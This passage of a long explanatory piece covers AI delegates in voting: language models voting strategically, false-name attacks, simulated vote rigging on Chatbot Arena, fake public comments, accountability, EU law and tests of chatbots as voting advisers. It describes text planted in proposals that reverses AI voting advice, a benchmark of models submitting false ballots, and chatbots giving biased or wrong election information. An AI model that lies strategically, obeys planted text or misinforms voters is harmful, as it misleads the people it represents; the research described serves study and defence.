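The trick works for one voter but can backfire if everyone uses it. If all five voters kept their favourite first and put D second, D would win with ten points, although all of them consider it the worst option. Kiribati has used the Borda count in some elections, and research cited in *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that people there did vote strategically and that it was effective.

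Strategic voting can also improve a result. In the first nine-voter example, two C voters could switch to B and elect B, the Condorcet winner, instead of A. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) studies plurality elections in which all voters see a truthful poll and then change their votes at the same time. In large random electorates, the voters nearly always settle on two candidates after one update.

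In a small group, the same process can go wrong. In one example, four voters favour A, three favour B with A a close second, and two favour C with B a close second. The C voters switch to B to stop A, and at the same time the B voters switch to A to stop C, so A leads by seven to two. Once C has no chance of winning, the B voters return to B, which then leads by five to four. If the vote took place after the first update, A would win even though five of the nine voters prefer B to A. Delegates that all react to the same poll at once could cause this kind of accident, which is a reason for them to vote without a poll or update one at a time.

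### Language models as strategic voters

Researchers know little about how often language models vote strategically. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) found no peer-reviewed study that measured how often models find a false ballot that gets them a better result when they know the voting rule and everyone else's vote. They designed a test with 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options. In half of the elections, such a ballot exists. A program checks every possible ballot, so it can score the model's choice without relying on the model's explanation.

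The published results cover only simple baselines. A voter who picks a ballot at random succeeds in 22 per cent of the elections where lying can help, so a model with a similar score would have shown no skill. The random voter also submits a false ballot 93 per cent of the time when lying can't help, so counting false ballots alone would make a confused model look strategic.

The test will present each election to a model with four different prompts: one asks it to vote honestly, one asks it to get the best result it can, one reminds it that honest voting matters, and one casts it as an expert. Comparing the results could be more useful than an overall score, since whoever deploys a delegate chooses its instructions. However, each answer is limited to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, so the test may underestimate models that normally reason at length. A model that can run code could also try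 all 120 rankings instead of reasoning about them.

How easy a rule is to manipulate also depends on what the voter knows. With full information, random ballots succeed more often under instant runoff (30 per cent), the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, than under Borda (13 per cent). But when Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information, they found Borda comparatively easy to manipulate and instant runoff difficult, according to a summary by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues.

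Some evidence comes from matching, where a program pairs participants based on how they rank one another, as when it assigns students to schools. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that language-model agents mostly told the truth under two procedures designed so that lying doesn't help. Under a third procedure, where lying can help, some agents lied and got a better match, but others lied and got a worse one. Because the study tested matching rather than voting, it is only weak evidence that models can spot an incentive to lie before they can exploit it reliably.

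### What people tell their delegates

Owners can also be strategic towards their own delegates. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse two people, Alice and Bob, whose delegates make a joint decision. In this model, they don't lie, but they choose how much to reveal. A delegate fills any gaps with the language model's default view:

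reported preference = α × true preference + (1 − α) × default

Here α is the share of their preferences that a person reveals. The group decision is the average of the two reports. Each person wants a decision close to their own preference but wants to avoid the effort of explaining it. That effort grows without limit as α approaches 1, so nobody reveals everything.

The table uses the cost function from the simulations, −ln(1 − α), with a default of 0. People who take part in person express their preferences fully.

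| Alice wants | Bob wants | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision by delegates | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 81% | 0% | 1.2 | 2 |

When Alice and Bob agree, each relies partly on the other to do the explaining, and they get a decision that neither wanted. When they disagree, each reveals more to stop the other from shifting the decision, and their delegates reach the same compromise that Alice and Bob would reach in person. In the last case, Bob says nothing and does better than he would in person, because Alice's imperfect delegate understates her position.

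Chen and colleagues prove that delegates never bring the pair's decision closer to the two people's combined preferences than direct participation does. Delegates can still be worthwhile if participating in person requires enough effort. In the first case, the loss from each person's effort would have to exceed about 2.1, on the same scale as the other losses. The study tests the theory only in simulations, so it can't show whether people really limit what they tell a chatbot.

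If people could lie, averaging would give them an incentive to do so. Suppose delegates repeat exactly what their owners tell them, and Bob truthfully says −3. Alice, who wants 3, can claim 9 to bring the average to 3. In a larger group with single-peaked preferences, using the median instead would remove this incentive. It would not stop the free-riding, since explaining would still take effort.

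### False-name attacks

Two robots could avoid the Clarke tax by colluding, and a single owner can do the same by registering one robot under two names. Computer scientists call this use of several identities a false-name attack or Sybil attack.

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, showed in 2002 why participants in a computer network can't by themselves prevent one person from posing as many. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, they can only test one another's resources, for example by setting everyone a puzzle at the same time. Someone with ten times the computing power can solve ten puzzles and pass as ten participants. Douceur concluded that such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having equal resources.

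A better voting rule offers little protection against fake voters. Drawing one ballot at random removes any reason to lie, but someone who submits ten ballots has ten chances of being drawn. In 2008, Vincent Conitzer worked out which rules treat all options alike and let nobody gain by voting more than once or by staying away.

With two options, X and Y, a rule that meets these requirements has to toss a coin whenever each option has at least one vote. An extra vote for X can't raise X's chances, because an X supporter would then gain by voting twice. It can't lower them either, because an X supporter would then do better to stay at home. The same is true of Y, so the numbers of votes make no difference. Since the rule must also treat the options equally, each has a 50 per cent chance, even if X is a park that 999 residents want and Y is a car park that only one wants.

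Conitzer found that with three or more options, the rule can do no better than pick two at random, choose one of them if all the voters prefer it to the other, and otherwise toss a coin between them. It can also ignore the votes some or all of the time and pick an option at random. A group that wants the number of supporters to affect the result therefore has to limit how many votes each person can cast.

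### Identity checks and voting fees

The most direct way to prevent fake votes is to check each voter's identity against a passport or an electoral roll. This makes extra votes difficult, but it excludes people without documents and can create a record of who took part. If the same system also stores the ballots, a leak could reveal how people voted. An identity service can reduce this risk by giving each person an anonymous, single-use voting code, but voters then have to trust that nobody links the codes to names.

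Proof of personhood aims to show that an account belongs to a living person who has no other account, without necessarily revealing who that person is. For example, a service might scan people's irises, or require them all to attend meetings at the same time so that nobody can attend twice. Scanning involves sensitive biometric data, and meetings exclude people who can't travel or take time off. Both methods can limit the number of votes, but neither prevents someone from selling access to their account or letting a program decide how to vote.

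A fee for each vote makes large attacks expensive without requiring identity checks, but it discourages honest voters and favours the rich. DAOs have a similar safeguard. Splitting 100 tokens among ten accounts doesn't create extra votes, but buying more tokens does.

People with fake accounts can also exploit the way the fee rises. Under quadratic voting, one vote costs one credit, two cost four and ten cost 100, so people pay more per vote to express a stronger preference. Someone with ten accounts could buy one vote with each and pay only ten credits. This discount would undermine the rule's aim of limiting the influence of money.

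Identity checks don't help if an attacker changes how real voters' software votes. In Hall's trial of AI voting advice, text added to a proposal could reverse the recommendation. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) found that an attacker who knew only one agent could still mislead the whole group. If a thousand people use AI delegates based on the same model, a misleading passage in one proposal might change hundreds of ballots, all from verified voters. Using different models could limit the damage, but only if the same text doesn't fool them too.

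### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have studied these problems in detail on Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. Users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site calculates scores with the same formula that developers use in preference training, so its ranking resembles a Borda count. A high rank brings publicity and can affect a company's revenue, so developers have a motive to cheat.

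Voting-based leaderboards hide the models' names to stop users from favouring a particular model. But in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify a target model from its answers more than 95 per cent of the time. They then simulated an attacker who voted only when the target seemed to be one of the two models being compared.

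| Target model | Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attack needs few votes but tens of thousands of prompts, because the target appears in only one or two of every hundred comparisons. A limit on prompts per user would slow the attack considerably.

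*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack that also rigs votes on pairs that don't include the target model. These votes can help the target because they change its rivals' scores. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared.

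That simulation let the attacker identify every model perfectly. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the average gain fell to about five places when the attacker had access to past votes, and three when the attacker saw only the public scores.

Fleisig and colleagues tested several attacks on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. False votes making up at most 10 per cent of the total raised some models by up to 20 places. Adding as many as ten copies of another model raised a target model by up to 15 places without any false votes. Copies help if the target beats them more reliably than its rivals do, as adding a slightly worse version of answer Y helped Y in the preference-training example.

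Choosing prompts that suit the target model also raised its rank. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, a language it did well in. Every added vote could be an honest judgement of the two answers, so checking voters' identities or looking for suspicious votes might not reveal the attack.

Combining copies with chosen prompts produced the largest gain, 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places. Gains of two or three places typically required less than 2 per cent of the 100,000 votes, but the number required grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. On LMArena's text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, 2 per cent would be more than 100,000 votes.

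All these attacks took place in offline simulations. The studies therefore show that the ranking is vulnerable, but not that anyone has exploited it. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking, though an attack that looked like ordinary voting could have gone unnoticed.

There is more direct evidence that companies can raise their scores without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Scores depend partly on luck, so the best of several is usually too high. In a simulation, testing ten versions added about 100 points to the highest score. Singh and colleagues also submitted variants to the real site and found that even submitting identical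 models could produce a higher best score. Fleisig and colleagues note that the extent of the problem is disputed.

### Defences since 2025

When Huang and colleagues contacted Chatbot Arena in August 2024, it already limited how fast users could vote, blocked bots and looked for malicious users. It then began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. Huang and colleagues estimate that the combined measures make an attack much more expensive. But language models have made it easier to automate tasks that once required a person, so such tests alone may become less useful.

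Looking for unusual voting patterns helps against careless attackers. Min and colleagues found that suspending users who kept repeating the same choice removed 80 per cent of the gain from one simple attack. When attackers made about a fifth of their votes look normal, the detector caught only 20 per cent of them, and they lost less than 15 per cent of their gain in rank.

Another defence discards votes that contradict a strong expectation, such as votes for a model that usually loses. Even against a strict version, the more efficient attacks gained six or seven places in the ranking. This defence would also discard honest votes from people who preferred the weaker model's answer, and make mistakes in the ranking harder to correct.

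Fleisig and colleagues propose changing the count to one based on the version of Borda used in Nauru, where a first place earns one point, a second place half a point, a third place a third of a point, and so on. In the five-voter example, a single voter could still use the trick to elect B. But if all five put D second, D would get only 2.5 points and lose, because A and B would have at least 2.75 each.

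On the leaderboard, a version of this method cut the largest gain from adding copies to eight places, down from 15, but the average gain across models rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. The method limits the largest gains but doesn't prevent small ones, and a small gain may be enough for a company that only needs to move from second to first.

### Public comments and AI swarms

Fake participants can also influence decisions that don't involve a vote. US agencies invite public comments on many proposed rules and are supposed to consider the arguments instead of counting supporters. In 2017, before modern language models were widely available, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its internet regulations. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, including about 7.7 million that one college student submitted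 under invented names.

Language models make it easier to write comments that don't look copied. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people in a later test couldn't reliably tell them from human ones. Weiss then withdrew his comments. His experiment showed that a government website would accept AI-written comments in bulk, but didn't test whether the comments could change a decision.

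Groups of agents could go further by posting, replying to critics and adjusting their message as a discussion develops. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) cites an article in *Science* that warns that "malicious AI swarms" can manipulate online discussion and erode trust in institutions. This warning doesn't show that coordinated agents have changed the result of a vote. The only misuse that Almeida and colleagues describe as already happening is cyberattacks and fraud.

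An agency can limit the effect of fake comments by grouping them by argument, because a new objection to a rule deserves an answer whether one person or a million accounts submit it. The agency can also ask a random sample of commenters to confirm that they wrote their comments. If 10 per cent of the comments are fake, a sample of 50 has a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one. To find out how many people support a rule, the agency can survey a random sample of the population, which fake accounts can't join by submitting comments.

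## Responsibility, law and the concentration of influence

Identity checks can establish that every voter is a real person, but not who is responsible when a voter's software casts the wrong ballot. Suppose a housing cooperative with 1,000 members lets them use AI delegates to vote on whether to turn its shared garden into a car park. The plan passes by 520 votes to 480. Ana then discovers that her delegate voted for the car park, although she uses the garden every day. About 60 neighbours with the same delegate make the same complaint. If 21 of their votes should have gone the other way, the plan should have failed by 501 to 499.

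### Who answers for a disputed vote

The mistake could have started with any of four participants, and each holds information that the others need to check the result.

| Participant | Possible cause of the error | What they would need to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, the voter | She told the delegate to keep her charges low, and parking fees would reduce them | Her instructions, and whether she approved the ballot |
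| The delegate's provider | An update made the model favour cheaper options | The model version, the company's own instructions, the text the model read and its output |
| The aggregator | The program counted some ballots twice | The ballots without names, the counting rule and the code |
| The organiser, here the cooperative's board | The proposal called the garden "underused land" | Who wrote the proposal, who could vote, and what tests the board ran before it allowed delegates |

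The causes can also combine. Ana's instruction may have been vague, the update may have made cost more important, and the wording may also have affected the vote. Ana, the provider and the board could then each correctly say that the ballot would have been different without the others. Almeida and colleagues warn that responsibility fragments in this way when several interacting systems produce a result. They want people to define an agent's goals explicitly and record them, so that its actions can be traced to a person. Such a record would show whether Ana gave a bad instruction or the delegate ignored a good one, but it would be less useful if she had only told the delegate to vote as she would.

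People who rely on a doctor or lawyer can usually hold them to professional standards. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that people who delegate to a language model may have no such recourse. The cooperative could provide it by making the board answer to members for the whole procedure, and the provider answer to the board for faults in its software. Members can vote out a board, but one member has little power over a software company. Daly made a similar point about fund managers who outsource their votes. Ana would still have to accept a ballot she had read and approved, since otherwise anyone on the losing side could blame the software.

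### Recounts and model judgements

The count is the easiest part to check. Anyone with the ballots and the voting rule can add up the votes. More complicated rules may require a computer, but two correct, independently written programs should still reach the same result if the organiser has published the method for breaking ties.

A language model's judgement is harder to repeat. The same model can answer differently from one run to the next, and companies regularly update or withdraw their models. If the provider replaced Ana's model the day after the vote, she might be unable to run the old one. A model that anyone can download avoids this problem, and fixed settings remove most of the randomness. Different hardware can still cause tiny differences in the calculations, which occasionally change a word and everything after it. An exact repeat would confirm that the model produced the ballot,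 but not that Ana wanted it.

Running the same model several more times with Ana's original profile can at least help narrow down the cause. If it votes for the car park in 19 of 20 runs, the original ballot was probably not due to chance, and investigators should examine the profile, the model and the proposal. If it does so in only 11, the original ballot was close to random.

The timing of the model's judgement also matters. A delegate that submits a ballot before the count leaves a record, and a simple rule then determines the result. If the board instead had a model read 1,000 comments and announce the decision, there would be no ballots to recount, and a second run might produce the opposite decision.

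In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting computers used in the 2005 federal election, holding that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of a public election without specialist technical knowledge. People can check a count of paper ballots by watching officials do it, but an expert's assurance that a model's output is reproducible does not meet the court's standard.

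However, publishing every ballot can threaten secrecy. A ranking of ten projects may be unusual enough to identify the voter, and a vote buyer could demand a particular order and then look for it among the published ballots. An organiser can instead publish, for each pair of options, how many voters preferred each one to the other. Those totals are enough to recount a Borda or Kemeny vote, but not an instant runoff. Outsiders then have to trust the totals, unless independent auditors check them against the ballots.

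### Personal and secret voting

A cooperative can largely decide for itself whether to accept AI delegates, but the law restricts public elections much more. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires a secret ballot, as does the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights for European Parliament elections. Germany's Federal Elections Act requires people to vote personally and forbids them to send a representative. The United Kingdom lets voters appoint a proxy, but the proxy must be a person who is eligible to vote. So neither country lets software cast someone's ballot in a parliamentary election.

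Voters may still ask a chatbot for advice before voting. German law also allows people who cannot read or mark a ballot to have a helper. The helper may only carry out a choice the voter has already made and expressed. By the same standard, a program could read the ballot aloud to a blind voter but could not infer her choice from her browsing history.

### Point 8(b) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Point 8(b) of Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, covers systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour. It exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software that organises a campaign's schedule. According to the European Commission's *Recital 62* page, the rule is meant to protect the right to vote from undue outside interference.

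The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply it.

| System | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI that recommends the party closest to a voter's views | High-risk |
| A campaign's chatbot that tries to persuade voters | High-risk |
| A questionnaire with fixed scoring | Not an AI system |
| Software that only scans and tallies ballots | Not high-risk |
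| An election authority's neutral chatbot about voting times and places | Not high-risk |

The classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, whether or not it changes any votes, so it leaves out systems that affect elections by accident. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can stop someone from voting, but it falls outside point 8(b) if the provider intends it to give neutral information.

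The Commission's examples don't include AI delegates. A delegate that recommends a ballot to its owner closely resembles a voting adviser, so point 8(b) would probably cover it. A delegate that voted without showing anyone the ballot could arguably fall under the exception, because nobody would be directly exposed to its output. That would be strange, since the second delegate takes more control away from the voter. A court could avoid this result by limiting the exception to campaign administration, which the Act's examples describe.

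The draft guidelines exclude general chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. But the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* points out that it is unclear how far the rule extends to those without such safeguards. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

Once a system counts as high-risk, its provider must assess the risks, document how the system works and register it in an EU database. An organisation that uses the system, called a deployer, must tell the people affected and assign competent staff to oversee it. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation can also become a provider by using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. A town that set up an ordinary chatbot to recommend candidates could therefore take on a provider's heavier duties. Having an employee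 approve each recommendation would not change the classification. Dividing the work among several agents would not change it either, because the draft treats linked systems as a whole, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Separate EU laws on political advertising and large online platforms still apply.

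The European Union's amending law also changes who supervises voting advisers. If the same company makes both the adviser and the underlying model, the EU's AI Office alone supervises the provider. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. A complaint made during a six-week campaign might not be answered until long after the election.

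### Inferred political opinions

Ana's delegate can also cause harm without casting a wrong ballot, because it holds detailed information about her politics. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation have the same protection as an explicit statement of it. By that reasoning, a prediction of Ana's vote is also protected, even if the delegate infers it from what she reads and buys.

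Explicit consent solves only part of the problem. If Ana gives the delegate access to her messages, it may also learn how her friends vote, even though they haven't consented. Ana can ask the provider to delete her data. Deleting a written profile is straightforward, but removing her data is much harder if the provider has retrained a model on her choices.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One ballot out of 1,000 probably does not affect Ana enough for this restriction to apply. The rules on sensitive data therefore offer her firmer protection than the rules on automated decisions, at least until courts consider such a case.

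### Tests of chatbots as voting advisers

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared voting advice from four well-known chatbots with that from Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online questionnaires that match voters with parties. The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 per cent (*AP warns*, 2025).

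Fifteen parties were available, so any two together would come first 13 per cent of the time if the results were evenly spread. That comparison is rough, because the test did not have to produce an even spread. A more telling finding, described by the research group AlgoSoc, is that several parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. The authority did not consider the bias deliberate. TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the authority attributed the faults to how chatbots operate.

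The authority ran another test for the municipal elections in March 2026. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Models probably have less information about local parties, which get less press coverage and often publish shorter programmes. A small party could therefore lose votes even if no company is biased against it.

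Later tests in Britain and the United States examined factual answers instead of voting advice. Before the Scottish Parliament election in May 2026, the think tank Demos put 75 questions to five free AI tools. Arab 48's *روبوتات الذكاء الاصطناعي نشرت معلومات مضللة خلال الانتخابات الاسكتلندية* (2026) reports that the tools gave wrong information 34 per cent of the time, including invented scandals and a false claim that voters needed to show identification. The head of the UK's Electoral Commission responded by calling for tougher laws.

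In the United States, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots before the midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Across all questions, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that a study by the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40 per cent of answers.

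These tests found large differences between products, but they used different questions and definitions, so they don't establish a single error rate for chatbots. In the Demos test, ChatGPT gave wrong information 46 per cent of the time and Grok 9 per cent. In the study that NPR describes, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions about voting, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used a programming interface. The researchers said they had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

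### One adviser for many voters

An adviser's mistake matters more when many voters share that adviser. Suppose 400,000 people in an electorate of one million consult the same model. If biased advice moves 4 per cent of them from party A to party B, 16,000 people switch, and the margin between the parties changes by 32,000 votes, or 3.2 percentage points. If 16,000 people instead switched after bad advice from different friends, with each equally likely to move in either direction, most of the moves would cancel out, and the net movement would be under 250 people about 95 per cent of the time.

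Actual use is lower, at least for voting advice. Erikson reports that nearly 5 per cent of British voters had used chatbots to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026. In the same electorate of one million, with the same 4 per cent effect, this would change the margin by 0.4 points, enough to matter in a close race. AFP cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information, but this may include people who looked up a polling place and never asked whom to support.

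A shared adviser's effect on votes also depends on whether people follow its advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that most studies measure people's intentions or reported use, not whether AI advice determined their decisions. They also list conditions that would weaken the effect, such as different prompts, users who distrust the advice and more varied models, although even models from different companies tend to make correlated errors.

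A model can also influence people without recommending anything, through the issues and arguments it presents. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats this as the main concern about reliance on a few similar models. It cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model moved towards the views it expressed. If half the cooperative asked the same model about the garden and it always began with parking revenue, members might debate the money and overlook the loss of shade.

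One reply is that influence over voters was concentrated long before chatbots. Parties tell their supporters how to vote in referendums, a few newspapers can reach much of a country, and two firms dominate advice on shareholder votes. Even a good online questionnaire gives everyone the same questions, so a badly worded question affects all its users. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues themselves note that media have historically had only modest success in changing minds directly, and that fears about online filter bubbles were overstated.

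But rivals can read a newspaper's endorsement and answer it publicly. A conversation with a chatbot is private, and the next user may get different advice. Outside tests reduce this difference, as the Dutch authority showed, but a tester can't easily reproduce what a chatbot tells someone after months of personal conversations. Companies can also change a popular model for all its users at once, and most users would have no way to notice a small political shift.

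Companies may also have reasons to steer users. Erikson notes that OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and warns that chatbots could suggest sponsored political content or promote their owners' views. She still wants voting advice to remain available. That is reasonable if many people would otherwise get no advice, but it makes independent tests before each election more important.

### What the safeguards prevent and cost

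The cooperative could have reduced the risk of a wrong result in several ways, at different stages of the vote.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | Ballots that owners would reject if they read them | Owners' time |
| Asking when unsure | Guesses about unfamiliar subjects | Interruptions |
| Warnings when rewording flips the advice | Votes that depend on phrasing | Several extra model runs |
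| A choice of models | One model's bias affecting every user | More testing and support |
| Audit logs | Undetected changes and unresolvable disputes | Storage of sensitive data |
| Appeal | A faulty result becoming final | Delay |
| Reversible decisions | Lasting harm from errors that people discover late | Uncertainty, and sometimes paying twice |

Human confirmation is most worthwhile for a single important question. A message telling Ana that her ballot would replace the garden with parking would probably have prevented her complaint, and reading it takes a few seconds. With 200 questions a year, the same step can become a formality. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that the value of confirmation depends on whether people have enough time, information and motivation to challenge the software, and requiring a click does little to show that they do.

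Having the delegate ask its owner only when it is unsure saves time, but this depends on its confidence being reliable. If it refers 50 of the 200 questions to Ana and is right on 95 per cent of the other 150, it still casts seven or eight wrong ballots, all on questions it rated as easy. The provider should therefore also ask owners about a few randomly chosen ballots on which the delegate was confident, to measure how often it is wrong.

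A rewording warning alerts the owner if the delegate's vote changes between versions of a proposal that have the same meaning. If one rewording in five would change the vote, testing five versions gives a 67 per cent chance of finding a change, and testing ten gives an 89 per cent chance. However, consistent answers can still be biased. The Dutch authority found that chatbots often named the same two parties whatever the user asked, which would have counted as a good result in a rewording test.

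Letting people choose among several models addresses this kind of bias better, provided that they spread out. If the 400,000 users in the earlier example were divided equally among four models, a fault in one would move 4,000 voters instead of 16,000. If nearly everyone kept the default, the choice would hardly help. People could also pick the model that flatters their opinions or, without knowing it, the least accurate one. Organisers should publish test results for each model, and could randomly assign users who don't choose to one of the better models.

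Audit logs prevent few mistakes by themselves, but the other participants can't settle a voter's complaint without them. The logs also record how she voted, which ballot secrecy and the GDPR's limits on unnecessary data both give reason to avoid. One compromise is for the voter to keep the full log while the provider stores a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. She could then prove what happened if she complained, but she could also prove her vote to an employer or someone buying votes, so this method suits a cooperative better than a national election.

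An appeal needs a remedy as well as evidence. In a secret vote, the board can't remove Ana's ballot once it has been mixed with the others. The board could let members correct their ballots before the count, and promise a new vote if there are enough credible complaints to change the result. With a margin of 40 votes, 21 wrong ballots would be enough. A two-week deadline for complaints would keep the losing side from delaying the decision indefinitely, but errors discovered later would go uncorrected.

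Making the decision reversible helps with those later errors. The cooperative could rent out a few temporary parking spaces for six months, then vote again on the plan before it digs up the garden. This costs half a year of full parking revenue, and it would not work for every decision. A town can't close a hospital on trial without losing staff and patients who may never return.
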